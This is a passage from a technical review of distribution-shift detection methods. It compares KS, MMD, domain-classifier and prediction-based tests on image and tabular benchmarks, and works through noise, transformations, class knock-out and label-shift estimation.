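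The domain classifier did badly on small batches. With 100 target images, it trains on only 50 of them, and its ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights to fit. The classifier overtook the hard prediction test at 200 images and reached 0.51 at 1,000.

MMD and the KS tests performed about equally well overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the KS tests use a heavy Bonferroni correction. Across the six representations that allow both tests, the average detection rate at 1,000 images is 0.57 for KS and 0.56 for MMD. On the class probabilities, however, KS scored 0.70 and MMD only 0.50. This is probably because a good classifier is almost certain about most images, so a shift may only lower a probability from 0.9999 to 0.999. The KS test depends on the order of the values, so it can detect such a change if it happens consistently. MMD's kernel depends on distances between probability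 vectors, which this change barely affects.

### Later work on the same images

Two later studies used this benchmark again, and both affect how much to trust the ranking. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) compared new detectors with the published 2019 rates. The new detectors were domain classifiers trained with AutoGluon, a program that chooses, tunes and combines models automatically, with five minutes allowed per test. Like the 2019 domain classifier, each one was trained on half of the data and tested on the other half.

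| Detector | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier, fixed ResNet-18 (2019) | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Domain classifier, AutoGluon, verdicts only | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Domain classifier, AutoGluon, probabilities | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| AutoGluon model trained on class probabilities | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Soft prediction test (2019) | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Much of the domain classifier's poor performance in 2019 therefore came from the particular network and from counting only its verdicts. With better training and a finer statistic, it nearly matches the soft prediction test at 100 and 1,000 images and beats it at 10,000. The fourth row shows why raw images work better when there is more data. The detector in that row learned from the deployed model's ten class probabilities, so it could not detect changes that were lost in computing them. Kübler and colleagues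 describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance: the pretrained representation helps when images are few but makes some shifts, such as faint noise, almost undetectable.

In October 2026, Pullu and colleagues reran part of the benchmark to check their own implementations before applying them to Trendyol's data. They used the same ten shifts, perturbed fractions and sample sizes, again with five splits. They tested three of the published detectors: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on sparse random projections, and MMD on raw pixels. The mean absolute error between the reproduced and published rates ranged from 0.030 to 0.053 across the three detectors. The rates were closest for MMD at 1,000 images and for the pixel-wise KS tests at 10,000, where they differed by 0.007.

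The random projection matched the published results least closely. Its rate was about 0.14 below the published figure at both 10 images (0.15) and 1,000 images (0.55). Pullu and colleagues attribute the difference at 10 images to the small number of values the KS statistic can take there, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. With 10 images on each side and 32 tests, a p-value must fall below 0.0016 to raise an alarm. A gap of 0.8 between the two curves has an exact p-value of 0.0021, so only a gap of 0.9 or 1 counts. A common approximate formula gives 0.0012 for the same gap of 0.8, which would raise an alarm. Two implementations could therefore disagree on many small batches, though it is unknown whether these two did so for this reason. The difference at 1,000 images has no full explanation.

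The reproduction supports the published rates but hardly tests the ranking. The three detectors it covered scored 0.54, 0.55 and 0.55 with 1,000 images in 2019, and those differences are smaller than the reproduction's average error. The reproduction left out the hard prediction test, the domain classifier and the soft prediction test, which ranked first.

### The tabular benchmark of 2021

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt ran six detectors on 21 classification datasets from the public repositories OpenML and Kaggle. The datasets have between 5 and 370 columns, and the smallest class makes up from 0.17% to 47% of the rows. For each dataset, they trained a random forest with default settings on 1,000 rows. They drew 2,000 source rows and 2,000 target rows from the remaining rows, repeated the draw five times, and tested batches of 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rows.

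The benchmark experiments cover 10 types of shift in 19 settings. Two types change the class proportions, two add Gaussian noise, two are adversarial attacks, and four imitate selection bias by keeping, dropping or adding rows according to their features. Averaging over the settings of each type gives 210 results (21 datasets times 10 types) for each detector and batch size.

The image and tabular benchmarks score detections differently. In the image benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues counted alarms separately for each split. In the tabular benchmark, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values of the five runs and counted a detection only if the average fell below the significance level. If four runs give p = 0.001 and the fifth gives 0.4, the image benchmark would record four detections out of five, while the tabular benchmark would record a miss, because the average is 0.08.

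The other difference is that their accuracy measure also counts one unshifted case per dataset, where the detector should not raise an alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm is therefore right in 1 case out of 11, for an accuracy of 0.09. Averaging the p-values makes the unshifted case almost impossible to get wrong, because without a shift, five independent p-values average below 0.05 only about eight times in a million. At 10 rows, the six detectors scored between 0.10 and 0.13, barely better than never raising an alarm.

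The table gives their accuracy and two other measures. The detection rate is the average of the ten published rates for single shift types and leaves out the unshifted case. The rank is based on an efficiency score that runs from 5 for a shift detected with 10 rows to 1 for a shift detected only with 2,000, with 0 for a shift never detected. A lower average rank is better.

| Detector | Accuracy, 100 rows | 1,000 | 2,000 | Detection rate, 1,000 | Average rank |
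|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature test on raw columns | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Domain classifier | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 2.96 |
| Soft prediction test | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 3.54 |
| Feature test on principal components | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 3.58 |
| Feature test on random projections | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.65 |
| Hard prediction test | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 4.63 |

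In the image benchmark at 1,000 images, the soft prediction test ranked above the raw-feature test, which ranked above the domain classifier. Here the soft prediction test ranks below the other two, and the domain classifier, now a random forest, is close to the top even with 100 rows. Only the hard prediction test keeps its rank, last in both benchmarks at 1,000 examples.

### Why the order changes

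In a table, a change in age or income is visible in one column, while a single pixel in an image means little by itself. Reducing the dimension hurts detection more on tables than on images. Principal components did as well as raw pixels on images at 1,000 examples (0.54 each), but clearly worse than raw columns on tables (0.51 against 0.69).

The model's outputs, however, contain less information on tabular data. Fifteen of the 21 datasets have only two classes, so one probability determines the other, whereas the image classifiers return ten probabilities.

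The ranking of detectors also changes within image data, so the type of data cannot fully explain the differences. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) compares a soft prediction test with MMD on features from neural networks. The soft prediction test was best at detecting changes in the share of patients with a disease, while the feature tests were best at detecting changes in how the images were acquired, such as a different scanner. With 250 test exams from EMBED, a collection of mammograms, the soft prediction test detected 25% of the acquisition shifts. The feature tests detected at least 80%, except for one that used a network with random weights.

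A weaker deployed model could also make the soft prediction test less effective. The random forests were trained on 1,000 rows, and the image classifiers on 40,000 or 50,000 images. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt examined the effect of model quality by replacing a growing share of the forest's predictions with random ones. The intact models were 87% accurate on average. The detection rates below are for 1,000 rows, averaged over the nine shift types other than the one that keeps a single class.

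| Mean accuracy of the deployed model | 87% | 75% | 63% | 52% | 44% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of the soft prediction test | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The detection rate rises by about 0.10 as the model's accuracy goes from 75% to 87%. At the same slope, a perfect model would add roughly another 0.10, only about half of the feature test's 0.19 lead over the soft prediction test in the tabular benchmark. This extrapolation is crude because random answers are an artificial way to weaken a model and nobody tested a stronger one.

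The choice of shifts explains more of the gap. Four of the ten tabular shifts imitate selection bias, while the image benchmark has no shift that selects examples by their features. The next table splits the tabular detection rates at 1,000 rows by whether the shift imitates selection bias.

| Shifts averaged | Soft prediction test | Feature test, raw columns | Domain classifier | Feature test, random projections |
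|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten types | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Four types of selection bias | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| The other six types | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Two changes in class proportions | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

When the selection bias shifts are excluded, the feature test's lead over the soft prediction test shrinks from 0.19 to 0.07. So most of that lead comes from including four types of selection bias. The remaining 0.07 may well reflect the weaker models and the small number of classes. On changes in class proportions alone, the soft prediction test ranks first and the domain classifier ranks behind the feature test, as on images.

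### What an average over shift types hides

An overall detection rate is a weighted average,

R = Σ_s w_s r_s,

where r_s is the detector's rate on shift type s and w_s is that type's share of the benchmark. Both benchmarks give each of their ten types a weight of 0.1. Nothing suggests that a deployed model will meet the ten types equally often, and a different set of weights can produce a different winner. Suppose a tabular model meets only changes in class proportions and selection bias. The soft prediction test then has the higher average only if more than about 80% of the shifts are changes in class proportions.

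The image results also depend on how the shifts are weighted. At 1,000 images, the soft prediction test's 0.70 is an average of ten rates that range from 0.10 to 1.00. Six are above 0.80, one is 0.70, and three are at 0.40 or below. The detector catches some shifts almost always and others rarely, so 0.70 is a poor estimate of how often it will catch any given shift. If the benchmark had included only its three noise shifts, the soft prediction test would have scored 0.40, and MMD on the untrained autoencoder, which trails it by 0.09 overall, would have scored 0.46.

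Two detectors can also have the same average accuracy but be better at different kinds of shift. In the tabular benchmark, the soft prediction test and the feature test on random projections both have an accuracy of 0.54 at 1,000 rows. The feature test detects far more selection bias, and the soft prediction test detects more of the other shifts.

Averaging over datasets causes a similar problem. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues found it "a bit odd" to average over MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the reproduction by Pullu and colleagues justifies the complaint. With 1,000 images, all three of their detectors caught every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10, so a pooled rate of 80% would misrepresent both datasets.

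The tabular results vary even more between datasets. When the target data contained a single class, the soft prediction test had an average detection rate of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.46 across the 21 datasets. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 0.5, so the test must have caught the shift nearly always on some datasets and nearly never on others.

Statistical theory suggests that no detector will be best for every shift, even on a better benchmark. *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests* (Janssen, 2000) proves that the choice of a nonparametric test fixes in advance a finite-dimensional region in which the test has high power. A distribution can depart from the reference in infinitely many directions, and moderate departures outside that region barely raise the detection rate. At realistic batch sizes, this limit applies even to MMD with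 a Gaussian kernel, which can detect any fixed shift given unlimited data.

Simulations give similar results. Rolke (2026), in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, compared many tests and found none that was reliable in every case. A test that did well on one pair of distributions could fail badly on another. MMD was the best single choice for two samples of continuous data, but Rolke recommends a small set of tests, chosen so that at least one has good power in every case studied. For data with more than two variables, the set is MMD, a test based on distances between examples, and a test that counts how often an example's five nearest neighbours come from its own sample.

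Almansour and Tonguz found much the same with aerial photographs, where the same detector behaved differently depending on the model and the target collection. They advise choosing a detector by its performance under the conditions expected in use. Kübler and colleagues give similar advice about their own method, although it did well across the image benchmark. They say a classic t-test is the better choice when two samples of a single variable are known to be normally distributed and can differ only in their mean.

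## Gaussian noise and image transformations

Gaussian noise and image transformations both change the inputs but not the true labels. The soft prediction test, the best detector overall in the image benchmark, usually detects moderately rotated and displaced images from a batch of 100 but misses faint noise even in a batch of 10,000.

### How the experiments create these shifts

Gaussian noise changes each pixel's value by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Rabanser and colleagues used σ = 1 for small noise, 10 for medium and 100 for large.

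They do not state the pixel scale, but their results fit the usual range from 0 (black) to 255 (white). On that scale, σ = 1 is invisible, σ = 10 looks like light grain, and σ = 100 hides much of the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, even σ = 1 would equal the full difference between black and white, and a good test would almost certainly detect it. Because the effect of σ depends on the pixel scale, noise levels from different papers are hard to compare. For example, *Failing Conceptually* reuses the levels 1, 10 and 100, while in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) σ = 1 is the strongest of four levels and 0.1 the weakest.

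The image transformations combine a random rotation, a random displacement and a zoom:

| Strength | Rotation | Displacement, share of image width or height | Zoom in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to 10° | 5% | 10% |
| Medium | up to 40° | 20% | 20% |
| Large | up to 90° | 40% | 40% |

On an MNIST image, which is 28 pixels wide, the displacements are about 1, 6 and 11 pixels. The 2022 study rotates images by 5° to 25° and zooms out instead of in, and *Failing Conceptually* (2021) adds shearing and flipping.

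### Detection rates on images

The rates below come from the 2019 benchmark. Each covers 30 comparisons, split equally between those with 10%, 50% and 100% of the images altered.

| Shift | Soft prediction test, 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | MMD on untrained autoencoder, 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
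| Large noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small image change | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Medium image change | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Large image change | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

A rate of 0.10 means three alarms in 30 comparisons. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and no ability to detect the shift would raise three or more alarms about 19% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the soft prediction test detects small noise. Medium noise is a little easier, with 11 alarms in 30 at 10,000 images. The text of the 2019 paper lists medium noise both as easy to detect and as hard to detect even with many samples, and the rates support the second description.

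The soft prediction test is clearly the best on medium and large image changes, while MMD on the autoencoder does slightly better on large noise.

Rabanser and colleagues also detected rotations already present in the data. The sixes in MNIST's training set lean slightly, so a KS test on raw pixels returned a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. In COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from many angles, their tests found a shift when the source contained angles from 0° to 175° and the target contained angles from 180° to 355°, but not when both contained a random mixture of angles.

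### Why a classifier's output hides faint noise

An image classifier relies on patterns that span many pixels. The noise in each pixel is independent, so much of it cancels when the network combines neighbouring pixels. If a filter averages 25 pixels, noise with σ = 1 shrinks to σ = 0.2, while the difference between a white stroke and a black background can exceed 200, so the class probabilities hardly change. A rotation moves every stroke in a coordinated way, so averaging does not cancel it, and a classifier trained on upright digits becomes less certain.

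Raw pixels can reveal even faint noise. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in almost every source image. Adding noise of any strength to all the target images makes such a pixel brighter than black in about half of them. The gap between the source and target cumulative distributions at that pixel is therefore about 0.5, whether σ is 1 or 100, unless rounding removes the faint noise.

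The 2026 reproduction by Pullu and colleagues supports this explanation. When every image was noisy, the median p-value of their raw-pixel KS test was below 0.05 with 50 or more images, so the test raised an alarm in at least half of its 30 comparisons (three noise strengths, two datasets and five splits). The soft prediction test's published detection rates at 50 images are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.53 for the three strengths. These rates also include comparisons in which only some images were noisy, but even if as many alarms as possible came from the fully noisy ones, the test detected at most 14 of those 30. The soft prediction test, though the best overall on images, is therefore probably not the best choice for noise.

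Two other tests on the raw data did worse in the reproduction. KS tests on random projections had a median p-value of 0.071 at 1,000 fully noisy images and reached significance only at 10,000. Each projection adds up about 28 MNIST pixels, which mixes the black pixels that reveal the noise with others that vary greatly between images. MMD on raw pixels reached significance only at 1,000 images, with a median p-value of 0.016. It compares whole images by distance, and different images are already so far apart that faint noise adds little.

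### Noise in tabular data

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt added small or medium noise to the numeric columns of their 21 tables. They altered half or all of the rows and half or all of the columns, and averaged the results over the four combinations. The detection rates are for 1,000 rows. The last column gives each detector's average rank for small noise (lower is better).

| Detector | Small noise | Medium noise | Average rank, small noise |
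|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Feature test on raw columns | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| Soft prediction test | 0.74 | 0.87 | 2.93 |
| Feature test on random projections | 0.41 | 0.66 | 4.26 |
| Feature test on principal components | 0.24 | 0.49 | 4.93 |
| Hard prediction test | 0.04 | 0.28 | 5.43 |

The two detectors that use the columns themselves catch nearly everything. One likely reason is that table columns often contain repeated values, like the black pixels. Suppose 90% of customers have made no insurance claim. Noise moves about half of those zeros below zero and half above, producing a KS gap of about 0.45. A domain classifier can also use these changed values, since a customer with 0.03 claims must come from the noisy data.

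Principal component analysis (PCA) does badly because it keeps the directions in which noise is hardest to detect. Noise with the same σ in every column adds σ² to the variance of every component, so a component with source variance λ has variance λ + σ² in the target. The relative increase is smallest for the components with the largest λ, which are the ones PCA keeps. If the values are normally distributed and σ = 1, a component with λ = 10 has a KS gap of only 0.012, while one with λ = 0.1 has a gap of 0.26. With 1,000 rows on each side and ten components, an alarm requires a gap of about 0.077. The test would easily detect the noise in the second component, but PCA has probably discarded that component.

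*PTED* (2026), which compares two-sample tests, adds white noise to MNIST images to imitate a generative model whose images land slightly outside the low-dimensional region that real digit images occupy. Principal components describe the directions in which the source images vary, so they are poorly suited to detecting images outside that region.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt did not rescale the columns in their tabular benchmark, which makes the problem worse. They kept just enough principal components to retain 80% of the variance. In a table with incomes in dollars and ages in years, the first component would be almost entirely income, so noise that noticeably changed every age would barely affect it. Random projections have a similar weakness, because the column with the largest numbers dominates each sum.

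The hard prediction test fails because small noise rarely changes which class is most probable. When it does, changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the class counts. The soft prediction test also detects smaller changes in the class probabilities, and it still works fairly well when the model is mediocre. In the experiment that replaced some of the model's predictions with random ones, the soft test's detection rate for small noise fell from 0.82 with the intact models to 0.70 at an average accuracy of 63%, then to 0.42 at 52%. The rate with intact models was 0.74 in the main experiment, so differences of less than about 0.1 may mean little.

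*Towards Reliable MLOps with Drift Detectors*, a blog post from Dataiku, where Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt worked, warns that tests on a model's predictions are unsuited to shifts that barely affect those predictions, "such as small random noise". The warning fits the rate of 0.10 on images much better than the 0.74 on tables. Part of the difference may come from the models. The trees in a random forest split columns at fixed thresholds, so a slight change can move a row across several of them, and the forest has no neighbouring pixels over which to average the noise.

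The two figures are not strictly comparable. The tabular paper does not give the standard deviations behind "small" and "medium", and unless the columns were rescaled, the same σ could be negligible in one and overwhelming in another. The tabular benchmark also always added noise to at least half of the rows, whereas a third of the image comparisons altered only 10% of the images.

### The dilution rule

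The share of altered examples matters so much because unaltered examples dilute the shift. The mixture formula from the first section also holds for the cumulative distributions that the KS test compares. If F_v is that of the altered examples, then

F_q(z) − F_p(z) = δ (F_v(z) − F_p(z)).

If D is the largest gap when every example is altered, the largest gap with a share δ altered is therefore δD.

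For K variables, significance level α and n examples on each side, setting the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of the KS test equal to δD gives

n ≈ ln(2K/α) / (δD)².

The number of examples needed grows as 1/δ², so halving the share of altered examples quadruples it.

The worked example uses an MNIST pixel that is always black, with D = 0.5, K = 784 and α = 0.05. The last column gives the smallest batch at which the raw-pixel KS test gave a significant result for noise in the reproduction by Pullu and colleagues, who tested batches of 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 images.

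| Share of images altered | Gap at the pixel | Images needed on each side | First significant batch size, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 41 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 166 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 4,141 | 10,000 |

In each row, the observed size is the first tested size above the calculated one. The calculation is too simplified to expect so close a match, because the formula follows a single pixel, while the test uses the largest of 784 gaps, which chance tends to increase. Half of the reproduced comparisons also use CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no black border.

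A check that does not depend on the pixel example supports the rule. If the number of images needed grew only as 1/δ, a test that needs at most 50 fully altered images would need at most 500 when 10% are altered, but the reproduced test was still not significant at 1,000. The results do not determine the exponent precisely because they include no batch size between 1,000 and 10,000.

The results for image transformations also fit the rule. In the reproduction, the raw-pixel KS test reached significance from 200 images when all were transformed and from 500 when half were, but not at any sample size when 10% were. Since 100 fully transformed images were too few and 200 were enough, the rule predicts that the test would need between 10,000 and 20,000 images at 10%, just beyond the largest batch.

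The soft prediction test did better on these transformations. At 10,000 images, it detected medium image changes in every comparison, including the ten in which only 10% of the images were transformed. At that batch size, a KS test on ten class probabilities can detect a gap of about 0.024 or more, so the transformed images alone must have had a gap of roughly 0.24 or more. The test detected small noise in at most three of the ten comparisons in which every image was noisy, so the gap from small noise was probably below 0.024, less than a tenth as large.

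The same rule holds for MMD. Its squared value shrinks by a factor of δ², while the estimate's random error when there is no shift shrinks as 1/n, so n must again grow as 1/δ². In the reproduction, MMD needed between 500 and 1,000 images to detect noise when all of them were noisy, and when 10% were noisy its median p-value stayed near 0.4. By the rule, it would need between 50,000 and 100,000 images at 10%. With 100,000 images, it would have to calculate ten billion similarities between source and target images, in addition to those within each set.

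Limiting a shift to some of the columns reduces detection less than limiting it to some of the rows. A KS test on raw columns raises an alarm if any one column has a large enough gap, so noise in half of the columns can be as easy to detect as noise in all of them if that half includes such a column.

The 1/δ² rule also applies only to tests that compare whole distributions. A check for values that never occur in the source data needs just one example that contains them. If 10% of images are noisy, a batch of 30 contains at least one noisy image 96% of the time, and a check that rejects any image with a grey border would find it. The same check would miss a slightly rotated digit, because its border is still black, as in the source data.

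## Class knock-out and other changes in class proportions

Unlike noise and rotation, which alter individual images, class knock-out removes some examples of one class at random. This changes the class proportions, but the examples within each class look the same as before. Knock-out is a simple simulation of label shift, and detectors often miss it. In the image benchmark, the soft prediction test detected knock-out in 2 of 30 comparisons with 200 images and in 21 of 30 with 10,000.

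### How experiments change the proportions

Suppose a class makes up a share π of the data and the experimenter removes a fraction δ of its examples. Its new share is

π(1 − δ) / (1 − πδ),

and every other class grows by a factor of 1/(1 − πδ), because the total has shrunk. Removing half of a class that had 10% of the data leaves it with 5.3%, and a class next to it rises from 10% to 10.5%.

Rabanser and colleagues removed 10%, 50% or 100% of class 0 from the target images. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt removed 25% or 40% of the largest class in each table. Lipton and colleagues instead removed examples of the digit 5 from the source data, so that fives made up a larger share of the target data than of the training data.

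Lipton and colleagues also used two other schemes, mainly to test whether they could estimate the new proportions. In a tweak-one shift, one class receives a chosen probability ρ and the others share the remainder equally. A knock-out among ten equal classes is therefore a tweak-one shift with ρ below 0.1, and a target set with only one class has ρ = 1.

A Dirichlet shift changes all the class proportions at once by drawing them at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of numbers that add up to 1. The smaller its concentration parameter α, the more uneven the proportions tend to be. With ten classes, each proportion averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for α = 10, 9 for α = 1 and 21 for α = 0.1. When α = 0.1, one or two classes usually account for most of the data.

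### The inputs change too

As noted earlier, label shift usually changes the inputs, although Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt write that it "assumes unchanged feature distribution". The overall distribution of inputs is a mixture of the classes, and the mixture changes:

q(x) − p(x) = Σ_y (q(y) − p(y)) p(x | y).

If half the zeros disappear from a set of digits, ring-shaped images become rarer and every other shape becomes slightly more common. The right-hand side can be zero for every x only if the changes in the classes cancel exactly, for instance when two classes have identical inputs and one replaces the other.

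The total variation distance between the input distributions q(x) and p(x), which limits a domain classifier's accuracy, is at most the distance between the class proportions q(y) and p(y). The two distances are equal when the classes do not overlap. The half knock-out therefore moves at most 4.7% of the probability, which is why feature tests struggle with it.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses the change in the inputs to help detect label shift when labels are scarce. It proves that, for one binary input and one binary label, a statistic combining labelled examples with predictions for unlabelled inputs has some power to detect the shift.

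Dividing q(x) by p(x) also shows why a classifier's probabilities suit this kind of shift:

q(x) / p(x) = Σ_y (q(y) / p(y)) p(y | x).

The ratio depends on x only through the class probabilities p(y | x), so a model that computed these probabilities exactly could reduce each image to ten numbers without losing any information about a label shift.

Kübler and colleagues show that the function that best separates two samples of equal size is p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the source density and q is the target density. If every zero is missing from a target sample of MNIST digits, this function equals 1 for a zero and 0.47 for any other digit. A user can see which class is missing by sorting the images by an estimate of the function, as Kübler and colleagues illustrate with this example.

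### Why the predictions change if and only if the proportions do

The hard prediction test relies on the link between predicted and true class proportions described earlier. Lipton and colleagues prove that this link holds under label shift when the confusion matrix is invertible. Here p_y and q_y are the true class proportions in source and target, and p_ŷ and q_ŷ are the predicted proportions.

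1. The model sees only x, so the true class affects its prediction only through x. The probability that an example of class j receives the prediction i is ∫ p(ŷ = i | x) p(x | y = j) dx. The model is fixed, and label shift leaves p(x | y) alone, so this probability is the same in source and target. Call it C_ij.
2. Adding up over the true classes gives the predicted proportions. In matrix form, p_ŷ = C p_y and q_ŷ = C q_y.
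3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives q_ŷ − p_ŷ = C (q_y − p_y).
4. If the class proportions are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the predicted proportions are equal as well.
5. If the predicted proportions are equal, then C (q_y − p_y) = 0. An invertible matrix turns only the zero vector into zero, so the class proportions are equal.

The model's probabilities need not be well calibrated, but C must be invertible. C is not invertible if, for example, the model treats fours and nines exactly alike. In that case, replacing some of the fours with nines does not change the predictions.

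The proof uses the label shift assumption only in step 1. If the images within a class change, the error rates in C can change, and the predicted proportions may then change even if the class proportions do not. The distribution of a fixed model's predictions can change only if the distribution of its inputs does, so an alarm is still evidence of some shift, but not of label shift in particular.

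### Estimating the new proportions

Step 2 also gives a way to estimate how far the proportions have moved. The predicted proportions q_ŷ can be counted without labels, and C can be measured on labelled source data, so

q_y = C⁻¹ q_ŷ.

The clinic model from the first section flagged 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. Suppose that on labelled August data it flags 60% of ill patients and 0.04% of healthy ones. If a share s of patients is ill, it flags a share 0.6s + 0.0004(1 − s) of all patients. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives s = 0.0496 / 0.5996, or 8.3%. This is higher than the 5% flagged because the model misses 40% of ill patients.

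This estimate is noisy. If the 5% came from 1,000 X-rays, the uncertainty in that count alone means the true rate could be between about 6% and 11%. The clinic also has to know the 60%, and 10,000 August X-rays would contain only about ten ill patients to measure it from.

Lipton and colleagues call the method black box shift estimation, since it needs only the model's outputs. They estimate the ratios w(y) = q(y) / p(y), which are 83 for ill patients and 0.92 for healthy ones in the example, and prove that the squared error of these ratios is at most proportional to

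(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where n is the number of source examples, m the number of target examples and k the number of classes. The quantity σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, here in the form that records how often each pair of predicted and true class occurs. It measures how little the matrix can stretch a vector, and it is zero if the matrix is not invertible.

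For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class in the source. A class that is rare in the source therefore makes the estimates uncertain, however good the model is, so Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when possible.

Epidemiologists were correcting the results of screening tests in much the same way by 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. They compared their method with kernel mean matching, an older machine learning method that weights the classes so that the source inputs resemble the target inputs. Kernel mean matching requires inverting a matrix with a row for every example, so they could not run it on more than about 8,000 MNIST images. Its error also fell more slowly than their method's as the data grew.

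Expectation-maximisation is another way to estimate the target class proportions. It starts from the source proportions, uses them to adjust the model's probabilities for each target example, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new proportions, and repeats until the proportions settle. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) avoids the repetition by updating the proportions from example to example, so the computing time grows linearly with the number of examples.

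Once the ratios are known, the owner of the model can retrain it with each source example weighted by w(y). Random error can make a ratio negative. For example, in a week with no flagged patients, the formula for the clinic gives a rate of −0.07%. Lipton and colleagues set such values to zero. They also advise correcting the model only after a test has detected a shift, since noisy weights can damage a model that needed no correction.

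The ratios can also be used to check the label-shift assumption. If the assumption holds, the source inputs weighted by w(y) should have the same distribution as the target inputs, and a kernel comparison can test this. If a new scanner had caused the extra flags at the clinic, the formula would still give 8.3%, but the reweighted August images would probably not match the January ones.

### How many examples a knock-out takes

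Consider ten equal classes and a perfect classifier, which gives each example a probability of 1 for its true class and 0 for the rest. When one class shrinks, the largest gap that a KS test can find is in that class's probability, and it equals the drop in the class's share. With n examples on each side and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, the gap reaches the alarm threshold when

n ≈ ln(400) / gap².

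The table gives this number, at which the test raises an alarm about half the time. It also gives the corresponding number for the chi-squared test on predicted classes and the accuracy of the best possible domain classifier.

| Part of the class removed | Its new share | KS test, examples on each side | Chi-squared test, examples on each side | Best domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 72,500 | 16,500 | 50.5% |
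| 50% | 5.3% | 2,700 | 500 | 52.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 600 | 75 | 55.0% |

The best domain classifier labels every example of the shrunken class "source" and everything else "target". After a half knock-out, it correctly labels 10% of the source examples and 94.7% of the target examples, for an average accuracy of 52.4%. With 1,000 examples on each side, half of them held out, an alarm requires 53.1%, so even this ideal classifier would usually miss the shift. A real classifier would first have to learn, without class labels, that zeros distinguish the samples.

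As with the clinic's outbreak, the chi-squared test needs far fewer examples than the KS test, provided that the classifier is nearly perfect.

### Knock-out on images

The published rates for the soft prediction test follow this calculation closely. Each rate covers 30 comparisons, ten for each fraction removed.

| Detector | 200 images | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prediction test | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
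| MMD on untrained autoencoder | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.30 | – |

With 10,000 source and 10,000 target images, a test on a perfect classifier should detect the complete and half knock-outs but not the removal of a tenth, for a detection rate of 0.67. With 1,000 of each, it should detect only the complete knock-outs, for a rate of 0.33. The observed rates are 0.70 and 0.40. At 500 images, the test did somewhat better than calculated. A larger source sample could explain this, since 310 target images are enough to detect a complete knock-out if the source has 10,000.

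The match is indirect because the published rates pool the three fractions. If it is right, the test would catch the two larger knock-outs almost every time and the smallest almost never, so a rate of 0.70 would not describe any single knock-out. It would also mean that no batch in the benchmark was large enough for the test to detect the smallest.

The 2026 reproduction by Pullu and colleagues also reports detection rates for tests run directly on the images. With 1,000 images, MMD on raw pixels detected 60% of the knock-outs on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. The KS tests on raw pixels and on random projections detected at most 27% on MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10. Each percentage is based on 15 comparisons.

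MMD's 13 detections in 30 are slightly more than the soft prediction test's 12 in 2019. So at this sample size, the image results don't clearly show that a test on predictions detects knock-outs better, even though in theory it should. The evidence for prediction tests is stronger elsewhere. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues found that when half the fives were missing from MNIST, a KS test on a small network's outputs had more power than a fast kernel test on the images, and nearly as much as a test given the true labels. The soft prediction test also does better on medical images when the share of ill patients changes.

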